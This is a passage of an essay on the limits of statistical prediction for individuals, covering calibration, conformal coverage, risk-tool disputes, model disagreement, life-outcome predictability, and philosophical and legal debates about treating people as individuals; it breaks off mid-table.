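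Statistical models make the choice between wide and narrow groups less stark by using data from one group to help estimate the risk in another. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, give an example from the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories of rising risk. Only nine people in the data were in the top category, and all nine committed further violence, so the raw rate is 100 percent. Imrey and Dawid fitted a logistic regression, the method behind the nursing-facility score, to all 618 offenders, assuming that risk climbs steadily from one category to the next. The model put the risk in the top category between 76 and 89 percent. This is probably a better estimate than one based on only nine people, but it is lower than 100 percent because of what the 609 people in other categories did.

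### Calibrated forecasts that ignore the person

Developers often defend a model by showing that it is calibrated, meaning that among the cases to which it gives a probability of 30 percent, about 30 percent turn out positive. Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can achieve it without looking at any individual case. In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 300 stay longer than 17 days. Of the 200 patients who have trouble swallowing, 140 stay longer than 17 days, as do 160 of the other 800.

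| Forecaster | Forecast for the 200 with trouble swallowing | Forecast for the other 800 | Calibrated? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all facts | 30% | 30% | Yes | 0.21 |
| Uses the swallowing note | 70% | 20% | Yes | 0.17 |
| Has a crystal ball | 100% or 0%, always right | 100% or 0%, always right | Yes | 0 |

The last column shows the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a longer stay as 1 and a shorter one as 0. All three forecasters are perfectly calibrated, although one of them treats every patient alike. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who says "50 percent" every evening in a place where it rains on half of all days. Those forecasts are calibrated but useless for telling which days will be rainy.

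The remedy is to check calibration inside subgroups. Among the 200 patients with trouble swallowing, the forecaster who ignores all facts predicts that 30 percent will stay longer, but 70 percent do. An auditor can catch this error only if someone recorded who had trouble swallowing.

Dawid proved in 1982 that if two forecasters have the same information, and each is calibrated in every subgroup that one could identify from that information, their forecasts must converge as cases accumulate. This almost implies that each person has a correct probability, but the result holds only in the long run. Changing the forecasts for any finite number of people would not affect the convergence. Nor can any method guarantee in advance that its forecasts will be calibrated in this way.

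The correct probability also depends on the information the forecaster has. Forecasts of 70 percent for 200 patients and 20 percent for 800 average 30 percent, so a forecaster who ignores the note and predicts 30 percent for everyone is still right on average about each group of 1,000. For a patient with trouble swallowing, the right figure is 30 percent for someone who has not seen the chart and 70 percent for someone who has. Dawid advises anyone who has the deeper information to use it rather than settle for the cruder average, which gives an insurer a purely statistical reason to open the chart.

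### No guarantee for each individual

Some methods attach a range to each prediction, such as "11 to 23 days", along with a promise about how often the range will contain the truth. The promise can take two forms. Write *X* for a person's recorded facts, *Y* for the outcome, *C*(*X*) for the range, and *α* for the error rate that the user will tolerate. Marginal coverage is a promise about the average person:

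P(*Y* is in *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*

Conditional coverage is a promise to people with each particular set of facts *x*:

P(*Y* is in *C*(*X*) | *X* = *x*) ≥ 1 − *α*, for almost every *x*

Marginal coverage is easy to get. In split conformal prediction, an analyst fits any model to one part of the past data and uses it to predict the rest. Suppose the rest is 99 patients. The analyst sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 6 days. A new patient with a predicted stay of 17 days then gets a range of 11 to 23 days. Ranges made this way will contain the actual stay for at least 90 percent of new patients on average, provided that the new patients come from the same population as the old ones. This holds even if the model is poor, although the ranges will then be wide.

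Predictions can be accurate on average and still be wrong for everyone in a particular group. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a hypothetical doctor who predicts a range for a blood-pressure drug's effect on each patient. The ranges are right 95 percent of the time overall but never for patients under 25. This is possible if those patients make up 4 percent of the practice and the ranges are right 99 percent of the time for everyone else.

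Patients would prefer conditional coverage. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can guarantee it for every possible population unless its ranges are useless. As Barber and colleagues restate the theorem, the ranges must be infinitely long on average at almost every *x* that no appreciable share of people have in common. When the facts include finely measured quantities, such as an exact blood-test result, the data contain patients close to this one but nobody with exactly the same values. People with exactly those values might fare quite differently from their neighbors, and the data can't rule this out, so only a range that includes every outcome is safe.

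The theorem still allows guarantees based on facts that many people share exactly. If a score has only a few tick-boxes, thousands of patients may have the same entries, and researchers can check how those patients did. But the score gives the same guarantee to all of them, whether or not they have trouble swallowing. No two patients have the same full chart, so a prediction based on the full chart can't be checked this way.

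Barber and colleagues then considered whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee of 95 percent coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude way is to demand 99.5 percent coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell on a single tenth of the population, the error rate there would be ten times 0.5 percent, or 5 percent. The resulting ranges are very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better.

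A guarantee is possible for subgroups that are named beforehand or limited to simple kinds, such as people within a certain distance of the patient on some measure of similarity. The more complicated the collection of groups, the wider the ranges have to be. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) still treats the impossibility as fundamental and lists several further attempts to find a weaker guarantee that can be achieved.

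A developer can therefore promise reliable ranges for hip-fracture patients who have trouble swallowing, once somebody has identified that group. For a patient whose group nobody has identified, the developer has to assume that people with nearly the same facts have nearly the same outcomes. This assumption is often reasonable, and assumptions of this kind make conditional coverage achievable as the data grow. But it fails for someone who is an exception in the sense that Cen and Raghavan describe.

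### Does one person have a risk?

We have so far assumed that there is some probability for Sam that a method could get right or wrong, but Dawid doubts this. If probability means frequency in a group, applying it to Sam requires a group of people identical to him in every relevant way, and no such group exists. If it means someone's degree of belief, it describes that person's information as much as it describes Sam.

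Dawid sees no reason why Sam's risk should settle, as we learn more about him, at a "deep" value that reflects everything there is to know. He also sees little prospect of evidence that it does, because the group of people who match Sam shrinks until only Sam is left. With enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air, the chance of heads might go to 0 or 1. Dawid writes in a footnote about "objective" individual risks that "there are no such things!"

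Dawid would still make forecasts about individuals. If asked about a prisoner who is up for parole, he would consider all he knew about the man and about others, then name the odds at which he would bet on the man committing a violent act. Other people would have a reason to listen only if his forecasts in many earlier cases had matched what happened. This seems right, and it means judging a forecast by the forecaster's record rather than by the individual case.

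A dispute about violent offenders shows what goes wrong when people treat individual risk as a hidden quantity to measure. In 2007 the psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated error margins for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. In its fifth category, 41 of 116 offenders, or 35 percent, had committed new violence. They used a standard formula, Wilson's interval:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

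With *n* = 116, the range for the group is 27 to 44 percent. Hart, Michie and Cooke then set *n* = 1 and got a range of 3 to 91 percent for one offender. They concluded that such wide margins made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals, and courts and clinicians noticed.

Imrey and Dawid replied that the calculation with *n* = 1 has no meaning. The formula describes a sample of *n* people in which a proportion *p* reoffended, and in a sample of one that proportion can only be 0 or 1, not 0.35. More importantly, shrinking *n* does not turn a statement about a group into a statement about one of its members. No formula could do that with these data, as an example shows. In one imaginary population, every offender has a 60 percent risk. In another, 60 percent of offenders are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. If we draw two people at random from either population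 and follow them up, the chance that both reoffend is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent, the chance that exactly one does is 48 percent, and the chance that neither does is 16 percent. The two populations would also give matching probabilities in a sample of two million. As long as we observe each person only once, we cannot tell from the data whether individuals differ in risk.

Repeated observation would reveal a person's own risk. A doctor can estimate one patient's weekly risk of a migraine by counting the weeks with and without one. A court would not repeatedly release an offender to estimate his risk of violence in the same way.

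Imrey and Dawid therefore distinguish *individual* risk, which would belong to one person alone, from *individualized* risk, which is the rate in a group that shares the person's recorded characteristics. Risk tools produce only the latter. The law's "individualized assessment" requires more than their term does. They add that if courts insisted on narrow margins for truly individual risks, they would have to abandon "actuarial and all other risk assessment", since a psychiatrist cannot provide such margins either. Their argument is the stronger one. Hart, Michie and Cooke were right that nobody can say with confidence what one offender in the fifth category will do, but the figure of 35 percent already conveys that uncertainty. Imrey and Dawid did not refute other objections, including that tools may rest on too few cases or embed discrimination, and that two tools may classify the same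 person differently.

### Good models that disagree

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, tested how much two models' risk estimates for one person can differ when the models perform equally well overall. Their test case was QRISK2, a calculator that English family doctors used to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease or stroke within ten years. National guidelines made patients eligible for a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, at a risk of 10 percent. The researchers rebuilt the model from the records of 3,855,660 patients, then changed it step by step. They added conditions such as migraine and anxiety, then the calendar year, then the region, and finally changed how they filled in missing measurements.

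For women to whom the original version gave a risk between 9 and 10 percent, the usual 95 percent confidence interval was narrow, running on average from 9.1 to 9.9 percent. But under the last version, the middle 95 percent of these women had risks from 4.4 to 16.3 percent, and 29 percent of them were over the threshold for a statin. Of the women the original version placed just above the threshold, at 10 to 11 percent, 57 percent fell below it under the last version.

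The usual measure of performance, Harrell's *C*, hardly changed. It is the chance that, of two patients picked at random, the one with the higher score falls ill sooner. For women, it rose from 0.86 in the original version to 0.87 in the last. A confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients, assuming the model has the right form and inputs. With millions of patients, that uncertainty almost vanishes, and the choice of inputs matters far more.

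These versions were not all equally defensible. Adding the calendar year caused the largest shift, because heart disease had been declining by about 4 percent a year and the original version did not account for it. This fault can be found and fixed, and Pate and colleagues estimated that fixing it, along with the other changes, would move 3.8 million people in England below the threshold. But even before the calendar year was added, the added medical conditions had spread the same women's risks across a range from 7.7 to 16.1 percent. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* found that scores from the successor, QRISK3, also changed substantially once the model accounted for differences between medical practices.

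For a patient near a threshold, the decision can depend on which reasonable model the clinic happened to buy. An agency can find out how often this happens by running two or three good models on the same files and comparing the results. The files where the results differ are sensible ones to send for closer review.

### How much of a life is predictable

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports the Fragile Families Challenge, the most thorough early test of whether better models would end such disagreements by converging on the right answer. The challenge used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children since birth. Using information up to age 9, 160 teams built models to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.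 The size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to find out why. They split the average squared error of a prediction *f*(*X*) into two parts:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E(*Y* | *X*))²]

The variance term is irreducible error, which is how much outcomes differ among people whose recorded facts are identical. No technique can lower it without new facts. The rest is learning error, the distance between the prediction and the true average for such people. Learning from more cases reduces this error. Recording more facts about each person reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because it multiplies the possible combinations of facts. The Challenge had 12,942 facts per child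 and 2,121 children with known grades to learn from. Even if every fact were a yes or a no, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible combinations.

The researchers then interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. Charles reported a grade average of 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15. That term he attended his online school from the basement, where he played video games, and his grades recovered when his mother made him come upstairs. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbor had got her ready for school every morning when she was small. Hennessey did far worse than predicted. At 9 she had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest answer on the form, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes called the police.

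No assessment at age 9 could have included Charles's basement. But a social worker who talked to the families might have learned about Lola's neighbor and Hennessey's mother, and a language model could have read about them in the social worker's notes. Some of the prediction error that looks irreducible therefore comes from information the survey didn't collect. The interviews do not show how much. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

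The best model for grades had an *R*² of 0.19. *R*² is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of predicting the average for everyone, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The forecaster in the earlier table who used the swallowing note also scores 1 − 0.17/0.21 = 0.19, and that forecaster separates patients with a 70 percent chance of a longer stay from patients with a 20 percent chance. A tool that predicts individuals badly can therefore still be useful for deciding whom to look at first. Such comparisons are rough, however. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that *R*² is hard to compare even among the Challenge's own outcomes, since 23 percent of families in the training data had one of them and only 6 percent had another.

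Later results vary widely with the outcome and the data. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, Breen and Seltzer (2026) tried to predict the age at death of about 121,000 American men born in 1910 from their education, income, race and other circumstances at about age 30. College graduates lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling, yet the best model had an *R*² of 0.013. Breen and Seltzer cite another study that predicted midlife social and economic status with an *R*² of 0.5. Free text may also improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The Challenge is best read as a finding about survey answers and the methods of its day, not as a fixed limit on prediction.

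Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions to be better over very short periods, because there is less time for events such as a father's death or a child's move to the basement. Sentencing may depend on what someone will do years later, which is harder to predict. Whether an employee can do a job safely today, or whether a patient needs skilled care this week, depends mostly on facts that already exist.

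### What a human judge cannot escape

Most of these limits apply to people as well as machines. The formula that Lundberg and colleagues use holds for any prediction, whether it comes from an algorithm, an expert or both. A judge's prediction usually rests on a small group of remembered defendants, and the judge does not say who is in it. A nurse who has looked after ten patients like the woman with the broken hip has the same 14-point standard error as a computer with ten records, and must also rely on memory. The theorem on conditional coverage applies to any procedure that turns past cases and a person's facts into a range, including the judgment of an expert with decades of experience.

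People bring assumptions that a table of data lacks. A nurse who knows how food gets into the lungs can reason that a patient who inhales it is in danger, even if the nurse has never met one with the same combination of illnesses. If it is correct, such knowledge can support a conclusion about that patient that, by the theorem, data alone cannot. A language model can have this knowledge too, since it was trained on the same textbooks.

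A human judge can escape one of these limits, the fixed list of inputs. In Dawid's terms, a reviewer who calls the nursing facility changes the information on which the forecast rests, and the correct probability changes with it. The reviewer may still get that probability wrong. Dawid warns that clinical judgments based on very detailed personal information can be far from valid, and he suggests that a court might do better with a short list of characteristics, set by statute, on which a tool can be reliably calibrated. A person could still appeal on the ground that the list left out something relevant to the case, as William Bolster, the truck driver with poor eyesight, needed to do.

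## Whether a statistical inference can treat someone as an individual

An appeal like Bolster's is based on the assumption that evidence about his own driving differs in kind from evidence about people with his eyesight. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer disputed that assumption in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. According to 森's summary in *統計的差別と個人の尊重*, a Japanese article on statistical discrimination, Schauer argued that treatment that looks individual also relies on generalization, which is neither possible nor desirable to avoid.

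### Is individual evidence only a finer statistic?

Bolster's road test illustrates Schauer's point. An examiner who passes a driver infers that the driver will be safe next year, and that inference depends on how people who pass such tests usually drive afterwards. Eyewitness testimony depends on generalization too. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, imagine that a bus causes harm and a witness recognizes it as a Blue Bus Company bus. If she is right about 70 percent of the time, about 30 of every 100 buses she identifies as Blue Bus buses belong to someone else. Courts accept her testimony, yet they typically refuse to hold the company liable merely because it owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. Some writers explain that the testimony is "about" this bus in a way that the market share is not. Enoch and colleagues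 reply that this only restates the problem, since both kinds of evidence indicate something about the bus.

If Schauer is right, an agency that chooses between a general rule and individual assessment is choosing how finely to generalize, and it should weigh the drawbacks of each option. Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), compares a ban on certain breeds of dog with a safety test for every dog. The test is more individualized than the ban, but it still generalizes, because it applies to dogs and not to cats. Testing every dog may not be worth the trouble if many dogs of the banned breeds are dangerous, most others are not, and mistakes do little harm. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view in *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979). It let the authority refuse to employ anyone receiving methadone treatment, though it remarked that a general rule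 was "probably unwise" compared with considering each applicant.

Schauer's premise is hard to deny, but evidence can vary in more than how specific it is. A licensing office could compare Bolster with truck drivers of his age who had optic atrophy, 20/70 vision and thirteen years on the road. That statistic would be very specific, but it would be the same however well or badly he drove, whereas the result of the road test depended on his driving. Narrowing the class does not make the statistic depend on his driving, and much of the philosophical dispute is about whether such dependence matters.

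### Using all the relevant information

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen asked in 2011 what a right to be treated as an individual could entitle someone to. His answer, quoted in Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, is that a decision maker treats someone as an individual if and only if the treatment is informed by all relevant information, "statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available" to the decision maker.

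Munch and Knudsen test this on an invented case. Parker, the head of admissions at a prestigious college, glances at Muhammad's CV and throws it away, because the name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate and Parker does not want to risk admitting a criminal. The rest of the CV would have been better evidence about Muhammad. On Lippert-Rasmussen's view, Parker's fault is ignoring that evidence, and using statistics alongside it would not be wrong.

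By this standard, an insurer that stops payment without opening the hip-fracture patient's chart has not treated her as an individual. Whether a language model that receives the whole chart meets the standard depends on the meaning of "informed." If it means only that the model received the chart, every such model complies, and Parker could comply just by glancing down the page. The more sensible reading is that each fact must get the weight it deserves, as Bayes' rule also requires. "Reasonably available" needs interpretation too, since a $1,145 driving assessment was reasonably available to the province of British Columbia but not to Bolster.

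Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen has described careful reasoning in general and missed what is special about wronging a person. The objection has some force, since a weather forecaster who ignores half the satellite data is careless, but nobody would say the forecaster failed to treat the storm as an individual. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018), Beeghly argues that each version of the idea of treating people as individuals either misses some wrongful stereotypes or fails to explain why they are wrong.

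Lippert-Rasmussen's standard also conflicts with parts of the law. Sex helps predict how long a person will live, so by this standard a pension fund that added sex to its other information would come closer to treating its members as individuals. But *Manhart* forbade the Los Angeles department to charge women more on that basis. A defender of the standard could say that the law has separate reasons to exclude sex, such as the history of discrimination against women. Then those reasons, rather than the right to be treated as an individual, protected the women in *Manhart*, although the Court described the protection as coming from that right.

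### Evidence of a person's choices

Eidelson distinguishes two senses of treating people as individuals. The thin sense means deciding case by case, using narrow reference classes, which can be done with dogs as well as people. The thick sense is a form of respect that only persons can claim, because they have wills of their own and shape their lives through their choices. Respecting someone in this way means taking seriously the choices by which she has defined herself and remembering that she may choose differently in future.

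This does not require anyone to avoid statistics. Eidelson thinks that even an inference from race is disrespectful in itself only when it displaces evidence of what the person has chosen. It may still violate social conventions about respect, which he treats separately. Ignoring race can sometimes be a failure to treat someone as an individual. If racial bias has distorted the indicators in a college application, an admissions officer who disregards race will misjudge what the applicant has achieved.

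This account is attractive for sentencing. From a risk score alone, a judge learns how people with a similar record behaved. If the judge also reads that the defendant left a gang and has worked for two years, she learns something about what he has made of his life. A score with fixed inputs may include earlier convictions, which usually reflect choices, but have no field for what the defendant did next.

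The account fits medical coverage badly. The patient with the broken hip did not choose to cough when she drinks, so a reviewer who overlooks the nurse's note has not overlooked any exercise of her autonomy. Gene Arline did not choose to have tuberculosis either, yet the law required an individualized inquiry into such facts about her. Respect for choices can explain why some failures of individual judgment are insulting, but the law also requires individual judgment about many facts that nobody chose.

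Munch and Knudsen also object that violating someone's autonomy is not the same as ignoring her individuality, since a person who wrongfully locks her up does the first without necessarily doing the second. Eidelson could reply that ignoring individuality always involves ignoring autonomy, but that would not explain how it differs from other ways of ignoring autonomy. Munch and Knudsen base their own account on agency. In their view, treating Muhammad as an individual means judging him by evidence of his own beliefs, desires and intentions, which his racial group does not supply. They add that people sometimes act as members of a group that can itself act, and that overlooking this is also a mistake. Their account is no more helpful than Eidelson's in the case of the patient's cough.

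### Burdens that people could have avoided

Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, first rejects the idea that the right to be treated as an individual is a right to personalized treatment. A tool with hundreds of variables can fit a sentence very closely to a defendant's characteristics while still treating him according to how other people acted. She also considers a right to be presumed law-abiding until one's own conduct shows otherwise. This explains what is wrong with searching people because of their group, but not what could be wrong with a risk score at sentencing, when the court has already established guilt.

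Her own proposal is that people are entitled to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the criminal law. Wrongdoing by some people does not justify imposing extra costs on others who resemble them. A predictor is therefore acceptable only if it meets three conditions:

- **Control:** people can deliberately change or avoid it, and have a real chance of doing so.
- **Transparency:** people can find out that the authorities use it, clearly enough to criticize the practice.
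- **Burdens:** any unavoidable extra burden is outweighed by benefits to the same individuals who bear it.

Age, sex and race fail the first condition. Jorgensen also excludes neighborhood, income, education and earlier contact with the police. People can change some of these in principle, but many have little real chance to do so, and using them compounds an existing injustice. She has no such objection to counting large purchases of ammonium nitrate fertilizer, which can be used in a bomb. If the police announce that they watch for such purchases, people with innocent plans can avoid making them or be ready to explain.

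Criminals could learn the list and work around it, but Jorgensen argues that this matters only if the predictor is weakly linked to crime, is easy and inexpensive to change, and can change while the criminal conduct continues. She draws a comparison with the admission test for American law schools, where publishing the criterion does no harm because applicants who practice reasoning to raise their scores also become better candidates.

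The loss of accuracy is a more serious drawback. Jorgensen reports that COMPAS, with up to 137 features, was right about 68 percent of the time by its maker's own figures, and that a simple formula with seven features did about as well. So a public formula can predict about as well as a secret one. But the seven features included age and sex, and Jorgensen concedes that a tool restricted to the predictors she permits may not be accurate enough to justify using it. She thinks financial crime is the most promising field for such a tool, partly because extra scrutiny harms well-off suspects less.

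Jorgensen offers this as a reading of the right in criminal law, and it would not transfer to medicine. Patients control almost none of the facts that bear on their need for nursing, and a model that had to ignore age and diagnosis would be useless. Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, takes a related approach that applies more widely. He regards profiling as universal in human thinking and not wrong in itself. Profiling becomes wrongful discrimination when it imposes unreasonable burdens, and its procedural fairness is a matter of degree. His approach can accommodate medical models, but it leaves open what counts as unreasonable.

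### The person in the data

Even a defendant who can control a predictor may not see what it has to do with him. Bjerring and Busch (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and identity*, argue that machine-learning systems represent people in a way that people would not recognize. We ordinarily think of a person as having a continuous body, a continuous mind and a life story that connects past and future. A predictive model represents the same person as a "statistical individual", a bundle of recorded properties plus any others that people with those properties probably have.

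They imagine a man who applies for a loan after years of overdrafts and overdue bills. He sees those years as the time when he learned to handle money. In the credit model, the same facts raise his predicted probability of default.

Their real example is ASTA, a Danish tool, no longer in use, that estimated unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for a long time. Its 50 or so inputs included whether the person let the job center send text messages, the average time of day when they had meetings there, and the longitude of their home. Bjerring and Busch call such properties "non-self-relatable" because a person telling the story of their working life would not think to mention them. They admit there may be reasons to use them. For example, someone who never has a meeting before noon may sleep at hours that suit few employers. But nobody can tell from the average time alone whether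 that is the explanation.

Bjerring and Busch identify a real source of alienation, but unfamiliar facts are not always bad evidence. Few people would mention a kidney enzyme when telling their life story, but a doctor should not ignore an abnormal result for that reason. Familiar stories can also mislead. Many borrowers sincerely believe that they have learned their lesson, and a bank can only judge how well this belief predicts repayment by checking whether such borrowers later repaid. Bjerring and Busch claim to have shown only that statistical representation differs from our own and may give people grounds for complaint, not that it is unjust.

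The contrast is also weaker for a language model than for a credit score with numerical fields. A bank could give a language model a letter from the applicant fully explaining the overdrafts and what he changed afterwards. The model would still turn the letter into numbers, but that matters less to the applicant than whether the letter can affect the decision and whether a false but equally moving letter would affect it as much.

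### Seven hundred gatecrashers

Philosophers and lawyers have examined the difference between individual and statistical evidence most closely in puzzles about proof. In a civil case, an American or British court should find for the plaintiff if the claim is more likely than not to be true. Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* restates a puzzle that Jonathan Cohen published in 1977. The organizers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 300 paid, and nobody issued tickets. A photograph shows John in the audience, and the organizers sue him for gatecrashing. The probability that he did not pay is 70 percent.

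Most people think John should win. If he loses, the organizers can use the same evidence against everyone else. Suppose admission cost $10, so the organizers collected $3,000 at the gate. They would collect another $10,000 by suing all 1,000 people for the price of admission. They would then have $13,000 for a show that could have earned at most $10,000, and 300 people would have paid twice.

Suppose a police officer testifies to seeing John climb the fence, and that this testimony also makes it 70 percent likely that he did not pay. The court will probably find against him. Yet in 1,000 cases with testimony of that strength, about 300 defendants would be innocent, just as at the rodeo. Accuracy cannot explain the different treatment, because a court would make 300 mistakes by holding everyone at the rodeo liable and 700 by clearing them all.

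The organizers' 70 percent is a calibrated but uninformative forecast, since it is correct for the crowd as a whole and identical for every member. But this does not solve the puzzle, because the court has no better evidence.

Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that individualized evidence has an appropriate causal connection with the fact it supports. If John climbed the fence, his climbing caused the officer to see him and later to testify. The head count has no such connection with John's conduct in particular. For predictions, the connection could be a common cause. The patient's cough on day 12 and her need for care on day 17 may both come from one swallowing disorder, whereas the stays of six earlier patients have no causal link to hers.

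Blome-Tillmann rejects the causal account with the following case. Hannah is the first to climb the fence, and hundreds of people in the ticket line follow her example. The organizers, unaware of this, pick her at random and sue her on the head count alone. Her act did cause the statistics, yet the court has no better reason to hold her liable than it had with John. A defender of Thomson could reply that this is the wrong sort of causal connection, but that reply depends on what makes a connection "appropriate", which still has to be explained.

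### If the facts had been otherwise

Enoch and colleagues answer by comparing two lottery tickets after the draw. The owner of the first has not heard the result, and his ticket has a one in a million chance of having won. The owner of the second has read the winning numbers in a newspaper, and they don't match his ticket. Newspapers make mistakes, so suppose that his ticket also has a one in a million chance of having won. Most people would say that the second owner knows he has lost and the first does not, although the probabilities are equal.

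If each ticket had won, the first owner would still believe he had lost, because the odds would be the same, but the second would probably have read his own numbers in the newspaper and believed he had won. Enoch and colleagues call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. A belief that John is a gatecrasher is sensitive if it rests on the officer's testimony, because an officer who had not seen him climb the fence would probably not have said that he did. It is insensitive if it rests on the head count, because if John had paid, 301 people would have paid, the share of gatecrashers would have been 69.9 percent, and the court would have reached the same conclusion.

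The test must apply to the conclusion. Blome-Tillmann points out that if John had paid, the evidence itself would have changed slightly, from 70 to 69.9 percent, so a test of the evidence alone would wrongly treat the head count as individual evidence.

Sensitivity is therefore close to responsiveness, which a tester can check with a paired test that runs the model on two versions of one file. But this test covers only part of what the philosophers mean, because they ask what would have happened if the *world* had been different, and the world affects the model only through the record. Suppose nurses record 80 percent of new swallowing problems, and when a recorded problem should change the model's answer, it does so 90 percent of the time. Then the decision changes in only 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of the cases in which a new problem should change it. The paired test would measure the 90 percent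 but would not detect the problems that nurses failed to record.

Enoch and colleagues argue that courts should care whether a verdict depends on what someone did, because otherwise it gives people no incentive to behave well. They do not think courts should value knowledge for its own sake, a mistake that *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* later calls "knowledge fetishism." At the rodeo, a man who expects the organizers to sue the whole crowd and win will pay $20 if he buys admission and $10 if he climbs the fence, so the legal rule would reward gatecrashing. If the court relies on officers who watch the fence, an honest visitor can expect to pay only once.

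This is a good argument where the law is meant to influence conduct, as in sentencing. It has little application to the hip-fracture patient, because she does not choose whether to develop a swallowing disorder that would extend her stay. Her reason for wanting a sensitive decision is that the insurer should pay if she needs the care and may stop if she does not.

Blome-Tillmann raises several objections to sensitivity. One uses the case of Sarah, who goes to a pub every Saturday because she cannot afford the stadium. One day she sees people gatecrashing and joins them. The only evidence against her is a photograph of her in the stadium and the fact that 70 percent of the crowd did not pay. Had she not gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. The verdict against her is therefore sensitive, even though the evidence is as purely statistical as it was against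 John.

This is a serious difficulty for a definition that asks what would have happened in general, but less so for a tester, who can keep Sarah in the stadium and change only whether she paid. The tester still has to decide what to hold fixed and say so. Blome-Tillmann considers a similar repair to the philosophical definition and replies that whether it works depends on how one describes the court's method. If the method is "rely on photographs of whoever is present", the case in which Sarah is in the pub is again a relevant alternative.

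Another objection is that a false belief can never be sensitive on the standard definition, because the person holds it even though it is false. If sensitivity were part of the standard of proof, a court that convicted an innocent person on excellent but misleading evidence would always have broken the rules. That seems wrong, because courts sometimes make mistakes without being at fault. The words "most probably" in Enoch and colleagues' definition leave some room for bad luck. The problem also shrinks if we require sensitivity as a tendency over many cases, which is how one would test a model, rather than in every decision.

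Blome-Tillmann notes that courts sometimes hold defendants liable on the basis of insensitive evidence. In market-share cases, for example, they have divided damages among manufacturers according to sales. Sensitivity is therefore worth having in many decisions, but the law does not always require it.

Jorgensen adds that statistical evidence is also weak because it is not resilient. One new fact, such as a friend's report of seeing John hand over $10, could sharply lower the 70 percent. She argues that the more a decision will harm someone, the more resilient the belief behind it should be to new information. This gives a decision maker a reason to keep looking for evidence, which sensitivity alone does not.

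### Other couriers' heroin

The appeals court in *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), a case Jorgensen recounts, faced this problem in a sentencing. Charles Shonubi had smuggled heroin into the United States on eight trips, but the authorities knew how much he carried only on the trip when they caught him. Because the sentence depended on the total, the trial court first multiplied the known load by eight. Shonubi appealed, arguing that nobody had proved the total with specific evidence, and the case went back to the trial court.

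The prosecution then offered statistics on the amounts officers had seized from other couriers who used the same method at the same airport. The appeals court sent the case back again. Judge Newman wrote that these analyses "relate to drug trafficking generally and not to Shonubi specifically". The law required evidence pointing to conduct for which the defendant was responsible.

The statistics fail the sensitivity test. If Shonubi had carried half as much on the seven earlier trips, the other couriers' loads would have been the same, and so would the estimate. The statistics also fail Thomson's test, because nothing Shonubi carried caused those loads or shared a specific cause with them. The first estimate used a fact about Shonubi, but it too would have been the same whatever he carried on those seven trips.

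On Lippert-Rasmussen's view, by contrast, the other couriers' loads were relevant and available, and a court that ignored them would treat Shonubi less as an individual. The ruling also reduces accuracy, because without further evidence a court can count only the last load, and that total is certainly too low if he carried heroin on all eight trips. The best defense of the ruling is that the state has to prove the facts that lengthen a sentence, and the defendant should get the shorter sentence when it can't. Witnesses, travel companions or payment records might have shown what Shonubi carried. An AI system that estimated his total from a larger database of seizures would have had the same defect as the prosecution's statistics, even if its average error were smaller.

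*Loomis* allowed group data at sentencing, which looks inconsistent with this. One difference is that the Wisconsin court was dealing with a forecast. Investigators may be able to find evidence of past trips, but a future crime has not yet produced any, so a forecast must rely to some extent on other people's behavior. This makes it easier to justify using statistics to predict the future than to fill gaps in proof about the past.

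### What the views require of a model

The disagreements are easiest to see in a single feature. Suppose a sentencing tool raises a defendant's risk score because he is 19.

| View | What a model would have to do | May it count his age against him? |
|---|---|---|
| Schauer | Generalize well enough to justify the cost | Yes, if age predicts well |
| Lippert-Rasmussen | Use all relevant information reasonably available | Yes, with everything else that is relevant |
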